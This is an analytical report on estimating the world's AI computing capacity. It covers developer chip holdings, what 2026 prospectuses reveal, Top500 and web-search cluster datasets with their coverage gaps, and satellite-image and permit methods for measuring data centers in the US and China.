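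The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares an earlier version of these estimates with the world's working chips and concludes that the five developers probably used less than half. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is 38% with a three-month delay and about 47% with a six-month delay. The second figure accounts for Google and Meta also having fewer working chips when installation takes longer; without that adjustment, it would be 51%.

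The rest of the world's compute went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems, and image, video and scientific models. The proportions are unknown. A rule covering only these five companies would therefore miss most of the world's AI compute, though perhaps little of the compute used to train the most capable models.

All five developers are American. Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced US chips in data centers outside China, and export controls still allowed this in early 2026. Epoch AI does not measure these rentals, so its figures for Chinese ownership may understate how much compute Chinese developers can use.

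### Models that cloud companies serve

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through Microsoft, Amazon or Google. When they go through one of these cloud companies, it runs the model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. It is unclear which company this compute should be counted under, because the developer may earn money from the chips but may not be able to switch them to research.

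Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for the chips that other companies use to serve their models, and Epoch AI follows each company's accounts. Anthropic pays for these chips and books all the revenue, so its compute total includes them. They made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve its models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so its total probably excludes them. Including them could add up to 25% to that total.

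The choice affects how OpenAI and Anthropic compare. In the table, OpenAI has about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Adding 25% to OpenAI's figure would raise the ratio to 1.8. Counting only the chips each company controls would instead reduce Anthropic's figure by 10% and raise the ratio to 1.6.

### What the 2026 securities filings add

SpaceX and Anthropic filed prospectuses in 2026 that revealed much about their compute. SpaceX said that its two Memphis sites provide about 1.0 gigawatt. Epoch AI used SpaceX's statements to make its estimate for SpaceXAI, so this figure does not independently confirm that estimate.

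Researchers can also use filings to work out the most an unnamed customer could be spending. CoreWeave reported $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, with 65% from its top two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, and no more than 10% from any other customer. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the annual rate its contract will eventually reach. Epoch AI took this as a sign that Meta had rented little compute by the end of 2025.

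Anthropic filed its prospectus in October and submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in mid-November. The accounts can be used to check the earlier press reports. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $4.4 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If the reported $6.8 billion for the whole year is right, the last quarter cost $2.4 billion. That is between the third quarter's $2.0 billion and the first quarter of 2026's figure of about $3.4 billion, so the press reports were probably close.

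The same figures show that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, as Epoch AI had suggested, but this explains little of the gap with OpenAI. Spending in the quarters before and after New Year implies an annual rate of about $11.6 billion at the end of December, only 48% of OpenAI's rate of about $24 billion. If the estimates of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI are both right, Anthropic must have paid about $1.10 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. That is plausible, because SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's newest TPU costs 44% less to run than a comparable Nvidia chip. The filing supports the spending figure, but the 1.4-gigawatt figure still depends on OpenAI's memo.

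Estimating the number of chips from spending has since become less reliable. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026, which comes to $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts its purchases of expensive short-term compute at $5.0 billion of that. At $1.10 per H100e-hour, the full $9.9 billion would pay for about 4.1 million H100e. If the short-term compute cost $4.50 an hour, as in Google's deal, and the rest cost $1.10, the same spending would pay for 2.5 million.

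The prospectus also complicates the ownership data. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy TPUs directly and to own 10% to 20% of that year's production. Sacra reports that Anthropic has instead agreed to lease Google's chips through Broadcom. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Researchers can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU, or that Anthropic owns the ones Google doesn't.

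Anthropic's contracts show who will supply it but are a poor guide to what it uses now. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum commitments are $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, $110.0 billion for Amazon's and $44.9 billion for Microsoft's. Its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion by November, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

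Some of the largest contracts may not last. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors notes that from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Hundreds of thousands of chips could then change users within a few months, while the ownership data would still list them all under SpaceX.

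## Counting clusters from public announcements

Even a complete list of owners would not show how their chips are grouped. Chips spread across hundreds of small sites can serve customers, but a developer that wants to train one very large model usually needs many chips in one cluster. Researchers long relied mostly on operators' announcements to learn how large the biggest clusters are.

### The Top500 list

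The oldest public record of large machines is the Top500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator submits the machine's result on Linpack, a test of how quickly it solves a huge system of linear equations. Entry is voluntary, and most of the companies with the largest AI clusters stay out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) explains that the test takes up machines and engineers that could be doing more valuable work, and that companies don't want competitors to know how much computing power they have. It estimates that in March 2025 xAI's Colossus had more than four times the computing power of El Capitan, the largest known government machine. El Capitan led the Top500 at the time, while Colossus was still not in the top ten in 2026.

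Linpack is also a poor test of a machine's value for AI, because it uses 64-bit numbers and AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Microsoft's Eagle is only about 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers, because it has GPUs and Fugaku does not. LineShine, a Chinese machine without GPUs, took first place on Linpack in June 2026. It came fourth on a separate test with lower-precision arithmetic, at less than half of El Capitan's speed, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

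LineShine was a surprise because China had stopped submitting new machines. In 2022 the country still had 173 systems on the list, more than any other, but its newest were missing. The South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes an unnamed Chinese scientist who said research institutions had "indefinitely halted" submissions. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, knew from research papers that the machines existed but had received no test results for them. Pilz and colleagues date the halt to 2022, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates it to 2023. China's own ranking did not fill the gap, since its 2024 edition left out all of the country's known exascale machines (those capable of at least 10^18 operations per second), according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful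 supercomputers*.

Fear of US sanctions is the usual explanation. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a conference slide on which James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University matched Chinese entries on the Top500 to institutions on the US export blacklist. Chinese operators had good reason to suspect that their Top500 listings led to the sanctions, but the match doesn't prove it, since Washington would have noticed the centers with the fastest machines anyway.

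LineShine's appearance on the TOP500 list does not seem to mark a change of policy. Lockwood heard that its designers had to fight officials for permission to submit it, and TOP500 (2026) reports that no other big Chinese system joined in November.

### Searching the web for clusters

Pilz and colleagues set out to build a dataset that did not depend on operators submitting their systems to a ranking. They ran automated Google searches for nine phrases, such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025. They split this period into 12-day windows and collected up to 160 results from each, because search engines list the most prominent stories first and a single search over six years would mostly have returned the same famous machines. They also searched year by year for individual countries.

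The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names of clusters and any chip counts from each page. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible clusters, which the team checked by hand, looking for each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date. They added machines from the Top500, Epoch AI's model database and other lists. The Top500 gives the number of processor cores rather than chips, so they divided by the number of cores in each type of chip.

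To qualify, a cluster had to be on one campus and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the computing power of the largest known cluster. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100e. The team analyzed 470 of the dataset's 825 entries. They excluded 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have been spread over several sites, 15 that were too doubtful, and 113 that were unfinished.

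Announcements of planned clusters can be unreliable. The French company Sesterce announced a 250-megawatt site with 200,000 GPUs, but 250 megawatts is too little to run that many of the chips it was likely to use. The dataset, which Epoch AI hosts, therefore lists 120,000 GPUs, based on the announced power. It also lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi and a rumored Meta campus at 20 million H100e each, and either one would equal all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A total taken from the raw file is meaningless unless such entries are removed.

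### The findings and what came after

From 2019 to early 2025, the computing power of the leading clusters doubled every nine months. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. Hardware cost and power needs roughly doubled each year. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer with about 28,000 chips that needed 13 megawatts. In March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and cost an estimated $7 billion. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% to 80%. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%.

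The growth trend held for at least the rest of 2025. It implies a leading cluster of 400,000 H100e in December 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's two Memphis sites had 615,000 H100e that month, and subtracting the original Colossus leaves about 415,000 for the newer site. For June 2026 the trend implies 500,000 H100e, but xAI planned to expand the newer site to 1.4 million during the year. If xAI kept to that schedule, the largest cluster grew much faster than the trend.

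The private share is probably above 80% by now, since named companies own most of the chips in Epoch AI's ownership estimates and smaller cloud companies probably own much of the rest. China's share may have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents made up a third of China's computing power, which implies that the country had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or a tenth of the chips sold worldwide.

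Epoch AI now marks the cluster dataset as deprecated and directs users to a newer one that measures data centers site by site.

### How much the dataset covered

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power in clusters that met their definition. To estimate coverage, they divided what they had found by an outside estimate of what existed:

coverage = chips in the dataset ÷ estimated chips in existence

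The table gives their figures by type of chip. The A800 and H800, like the H20, are chips that Nvidia made for China.

| Chip | Estimated production through 2024 | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20%–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8%–16% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
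| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |

The numbers of H100s and H200s in the table give 18% to 33%, slightly below the published range. The range is wide mostly because the production estimate runs from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. Nvidia later reported that it had shipped 4 million outside China by October 2025. That rules out 4.5 million by the end of 2024, so coverage must have been at least 21%.

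New evidence can also lower an estimate of coverage. Pilz and colleagues used a figure of 1 million H20s, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's purchases at about 1.5 million by April 2025. Those chips amount to 224,000 H100 equivalents, twice the total for all Chinese clusters in the dataset. The dataset recorded 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, but the team left them out of the analysis because they might not all be in one place.

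Coverage varied just as widely by company.

| Company | Estimated Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14%–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The figures for chips in existence are often weak. The Microsoft figure is 19% of the H100 production range, based on the company's share of Nvidia's revenue, so the uncertainty about production carries over. The Apple figure is a reported number of servers multiplied by eight. Zero coverage for Apple could mean that the search missed every Apple cluster, or that Apple bought far fewer chips than reported.

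Coverage estimates also depend on what counts as a cluster. The paper's text puts Amazon's coverage at 10%, but its table lists zero, probably because Amazon announced a 20,000-chip cluster in 2023 without saying whether it was all on one campus. Those chips are 10% of Amazon's 200,000, so coverage drops to zero if the cluster is excluded.

As a rough check on the overall figure, the clusters in the United States, China and the European Union total about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's later sales estimates imply that somewhat fewer than 10 million H100e existed at the end of 2024. That puts coverage a little above 10%, at the low end of the authors' range, though some of the chips sold were not yet running or were in clusters too small to count.

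Pilz and colleagues also tested whether they had found the clusters that matter most for frontier AI. They searched the dataset for a cluster that could have carried out each of the 25 largest known training runs, and found a match for 12. They describe about a third of the 25 as officially confirmed, but some of those matches are only presumed. For example, they say GPT-4 was "likely" trained on a Microsoft cluster in Iowa. Three of the 12 clusters were in the dataset only because a report on the training run had described them, so finding them there proves little. They found no match for any of the three Anthropic models on the list.

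### Which conclusions survive the gaps

If the dataset covered every group equally well, its shares would be right even at 10% coverage. The trouble comes from unequal coverage, which distorts the ratio between any two groups, A and B:

true ratio of A to B = ratio in the dataset × (coverage of B ÷ coverage of A)

Incomplete coverage is very unlikely to explain the shift from public to private ownership. Companies had about two thirds as much computing power as public bodies in 2019 and at least four times as much in 2025, so the ratio grew at least sixfold. Coverage of companies relative to public bodies would have had to grow by the same factor to produce this change on its own. Governments tend to be more open about their machines than companies are, and companies have not become more open over time. The dataset therefore probably understates the private share.

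The finding that the US leads China also holds, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The dataset has about five times as much computing power in the United States as in China. If coverage in each country is between 10% and 20%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10. The ratio also depends on the unit used. It is 4.8 at 16-bit speed but 7.7 in H100e, perhaps because many Chinese entries record only a 16-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues could check coverage against a national total only for China. They believe US coverage is similar based on the figures for chips and companies.

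A single large cluster can also shift the shares. Without Colossus, the US share would fall from 75% to about 70%. China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell again, and the authors say they don't know whether the change was real or reflects which clusters they found. Others have still quoted the shares as if they described the whole world. For example, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites Epoch AI for the claim that the United States has about 70% of "global AI compute".

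Pilz and colleagues chose not to compare companies or types of chip, and later estimates show they were right. In their dataset, Meta has over four times as much computing power as Google, although Epoch AI now estimates that Google owns more than anyone else. Google's TPUs make up about 2% of the computing power in clusters with known chips, but almost a fifth of Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025. Google had little commercial reason to publicize TPU clusters it used itself, because it wasn't selling access to them. The search phrases made the imbalance worse, because they included the names of three Nvidia chips and no TPU.

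The growth trend depends less on overall coverage, since the team calculated it from 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten largest when they started running. The trend could still be wrong if secrecy changed over time. Missing a very large cluster from 2019 would make growth look too fast, and missing one from 2025 would make it look too slow. The published 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7 does not account for either error. A comparison with training runs gives some reassurance. The performance of the largest company clusters, measured in the fastest number format available, grew 3.0-fold a year, and the longest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Together these would allow training compute to grow 4.2-fold a year, which matches the growth estimated from the models themselves.

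### Chinese clusters

Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips. Many give a speed without the number format, which can change the speed a figure represents by a factor of two or more. Others combine several sites into one total, or count server racks, which nobody can reliably convert to chips. Two Chinese-speaking analysts worked on these entries and often recorded a cluster's speed without knowing its chips. The dataset could therefore include about 2% or less of the Nvidia chips made for China and still cover 10% to 20% of the country's computing power.

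The 10% to 20% coverage estimate comes from comparing the dataset with national totals from IDC, a market research firm. At the end of 2024, the dataset had 1.46 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and IDC's total was 7.25 × 10^20, which gives 20% coverage, up from 10% a year earlier. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese clusters for 2021 and 2022, when sanctions may have encouraged secrecy, but the number recovered in 2024. They conclude that secrecy has done little harm to their coverage. But if IDC's totals also leave out the clusters that owners keep secret, the calculated coverage would look stable while the true coverage fell.

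The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had removed information or begun to serve malware. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) adds that the public file conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000 and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

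The precaution is reasonable because it helps keep sources from disappearing. But outsiders can't check whether two Chinese entries describe the same cluster, or search for missing ones in the same way. They have to trust the team on the Chinese entries, whereas they can check a US entry by following its links.

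## Locating and measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

A company can keep a cluster off the Top500 and never announce it, but the chips still need a building, and a large AI data center needs so much cooling and power equipment that much of it stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses this equipment to measure sites and publishes the results in a database, which it released in November 2025 and now calls AI Data Centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists 13 initial sites, all in the United States. The database now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

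Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one site if they are within about 10 kilometers of one another and share a chip owner or operator, whether or not a fast network connects them, so a site may not be a single cluster. The largest site in the database is Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100 equivalents. According to *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis instead ranks Google's operations around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, at the top, because it combines several campuses in each area and includes ordinary cloud computing.

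The new data also show faster growth than the nine-month doubling that Pilz and colleagues found for clusters. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. If both rates are right, computing per watt at the record sites rises by about 40% a year.

### Finding a site in Mississippi

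Epoch AI first learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. After reading that some were in Madison County, staff searched the area on Google Earth and found buildings on a large stretch of newly cleared land. They confirmed the find by matching the buildings to an Amazon data center that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana.

A data center hall can look like any warehouse or factory from above, so analysts look for equipment on and around it. Cooling units along the walls or on the roof appear as rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The substation that connects the site to the grid is typically a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, though in China it is often inside its own building.

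The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives more detailed advice on reading the images. Its author is a trained image analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Generators can be distinguished from cooling units because they have no fans. Most of these features are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which are small enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Recent sharp images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

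According to the guide, analysts are unlikely to find data centers from scratch this way because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI's experience mostly supports this. It usually starts from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another database, and searches images only once it knows the city or county. It has also found some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park, staff came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

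Once researchers have a location, they look for permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of planned generators and the power of each. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, although this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. Where they do, adding up the power of the generators gives the site's total power.

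Permits for a data center's main power plant can understate how much power the data center uses. Cleanview, a market-data firm, found 360 megawatts of gas turbines in the permit documents for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI rents chips from Oracle. That is less than a third of the power Epoch AI estimates the campus would draw at its peak, because the grid supplies power too.

Permits matter more than usual for the Mississippi site because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI cannot estimate their power from cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* instead uses images, regulatory filings and outside reporting to estimate 284 megawatts of IT power. This amounts to 214,000 H100 equivalents if Amazon filled the buildings with its Trainium2 chips. The entry names Anthropic as the user but marks this as speculative.

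### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system gives an idea of how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas convert the result to power:

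IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, and dividing by the cooling overhead excludes that heat from the estimate. The overhead therefore lies between 1 and the peak PUE, the site's PUE at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

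A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first step works. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. For equipment of this type and size, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the site allows a check, because it puts the towers' nominal capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which stands for 4,396 watts of heat:

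144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The model's estimate is within 1% of the permit figure, but this only confirms the capacity of the cooling towers. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would correspond to 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, assigns 79 megawatts to each building. Google may have installed far more cooling than its present servers need, to allow for breakdowns, hot weather or denser chips in the future. Someone who applied the formula without other evidence would get more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

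Equipment specifications suggest that the model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with a different estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Staff had tuned the model on the same reference data, so these comparisons somewhat overstate its accuracy.

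Analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval would be a factor of about 1.5 either way, similar to that for Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales.

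The worst known error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Cooling towers evaporate water, so they can remove much more heat than dry units that look similar from above. Staff caught the mistake because the estimate was so implausible, but they might miss one that made an estimate 50% too high.

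Comparing several kinds of evidence protects against such mistakes, though few sites are as well documented as Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI had six sources on that campus's total power, including direct reports and its own models of cooling and chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147. Crusoe, the company building the campus, had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. The two figures are consistent, since 147 divided by 103 is about 1.4, the usual peak PUE.

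### From power to chips

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or their power use, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The results for power have been better than they expected. They were right about the chips, which no image of a finished building can show, and Epoch AI has to infer them:

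number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. Including them, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks needs about 2,090, as in the estimate for OpenAI. So 100 megawatts can run 69,000 H100s or 48,000 Blackwells, which are equivalent to 121,000 H100s. Mistaking one type for the other therefore makes the estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of about 1.8, more than the typical error in estimating power.

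The range is wider across all the chips in use. The last two rows of the table are scaled to 100 megawatts and come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database.

| Chip | Number in 100 MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Google TPUv7, at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C, at Horinger in China | 66,000 | 48,000 |

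Epoch AI usually guesses which type of chip a data center uses from its owner and opening date. It starts with its estimates of which chips each company owned and assumes that the chips began operating one quarter after Nvidia or another designer sold them. For example, it assigns Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, and a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 to a Google building from early 2026. This method risks circularity because some ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from the data center research itself. Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the estimates that are independent of that research.

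The Omaha entry lists 79 megawatts for each of the five buildings, including two that Google has yet to build. Epoch AI estimates that the first building provides 40,000 H100 equivalents from April 2024, and expects the fifth to add about 400,000 in 2028. Since the power is the same, the tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about chips.

Revisions to estimates of computing capacity can be large. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that the campus held only Huawei's 910C chips. The revised estimate includes about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, which are much slower, and several other types of Huawei chip.

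### Checking construction against announcements

Satellite images taken months apart are good evidence of construction progress, and they can show that an announcement is wrong. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before the announcement confirms this, showing disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from April 3, which shows unfinished foundations, and with later images, which show the frame still incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

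Images have also shown a company exceeding its permits. At xAI's first Memphis site, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for 15, according to the Federation. After public complaints, xAI removed some of them, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Someone hired a plane to take the spring photographs, but the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images.

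The date a finished building starts operating is harder to determine. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images, and the Federation points to a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that measures heat at 3.5-meter resolution. But the opening date in the database is often an extrapolation. At Abilene, Oracle's statements support the dates for the first six buildings. Oracle had given no date for the last two. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened, and estimated that they would open seven months later. The database's figure for the campus therefore rose on November 1 from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100e, which makes Abilene the world's second-largest site instead of the fifth.

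Forecasts further ahead have been too optimistic. At its launch in November 2025, the Epoch AI database projected that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power between January and July 2026. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, projected to pass in May, now has 676 megawatts of IT power, or about 950 in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called borderline, is a little smaller. Abilene passed 1 gigawatt in November at the earliest, instead of July. Owners also change their plans after construction begins, as when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

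### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Researchers developed these methods using American buildings and permits. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied them to a Huawei campus that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The north zone buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers. They used the cooling model to estimate the IT power of the remaining four buildings at 286 megawatts.

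Three of the four buildings showed signs of running. One image appears to show water vapor above the cooling towers. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. The Federation's guide, by contrast, suggests that parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity at a finished site. The researchers had no US-style permit for the fourth building, but they found a local government notice that it had passed a completion filing around September 23. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months for installing servers, which gives an estimated opening in December.

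The database entry gives 170 megawatts for the three working buildings and 216 for all four, well below the cooling model's 286. The entry is lower because Epoch AI applied to Huawei's buildings a reported figure that about 76% of server racks in the Horinger development zone were occupied. Nobody outside Huawei knows whether its own rate is higher or lower. If its three working buildings were full, the estimate of their computing power would rise by about a third.

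The number and type of chips are also inferred. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month delay before installation to estimate that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. They checked this against total sales and found that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but it doesn't confirm that Huawei installed them there.

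Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a factor of almost four, but it still supports their main conclusion that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site. They put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, and the interval implies roughly 3% to 12%. With Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2, the share falls to about 5% and the top of the interval to just under 10%.

Horinger's rank within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye name only two sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed it. One is the Wuhu campus, now listed in the database at 53,000 H100e, which is larger than Horinger only in projected capacity. The study shows that the method can produce an estimate in China, but not how accurate the estimate is, because none of these sites has an official figure.

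### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database covered about 15% when it launched 13 months earlier. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from estimates of chip sales, which are themselves uncertain. The database could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to 70% of capacity.

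If the missing chips use about as much power for each H100e as the ones Epoch AI has found, they need around 18 gigawatts. That would fill more than 180 sites of 100 megawatts, or 900 of 20 megawatts. Smaller sites attract less press and may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, so they probably hold many of the missing chips. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, although an owner can put new chips in an old building. A company that wanted to hide a large amount of computing could spread it over such places, but the links between the chips would be slower.

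The design of some large sites prevents measurement. For example, a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no visible fans. Epoch AI expects such designs to become rarer as chips draw more power.

Coverage of each country depends mostly on how hard Epoch AI has looked there. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, and it accepts smaller ones abroad for balance. Only some local governments put permits online, and without permits researchers learn little about a site before construction starts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their count for SemiAnalysis includes more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, for all kinds of computing, but the underlying data are for sale rather than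 public.

Images also cannot identify the tenant, and estimates of computing power can depend on who the tenant is. In October 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Meta was probably the tenant of a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch AI expected Meta to install a different mix of chips, so it cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

### Shell companies and secrecy agreements

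Developers often apply for permits through a company created for a single site, which makes the tenant harder to identify. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, an article in an infrastructure newsletter, traced several of these companies in Texas. Abilene DC 1 LLC, formed in June 2024, applied for an air permit for ten gas turbines with a total capacity of about 360 megawatts. Its name includes neither Crusoe nor OpenAI, but the county and the turbines match what Cleanview reports for Stargate Abilene. Another company gave a rented mailbox as its address, but its name began with "Poolside" and its application listed a contact email address at Poolside, an AI developer. Searching by county and equipment would find both filings, including the first, which a search for well-known company names would miss.

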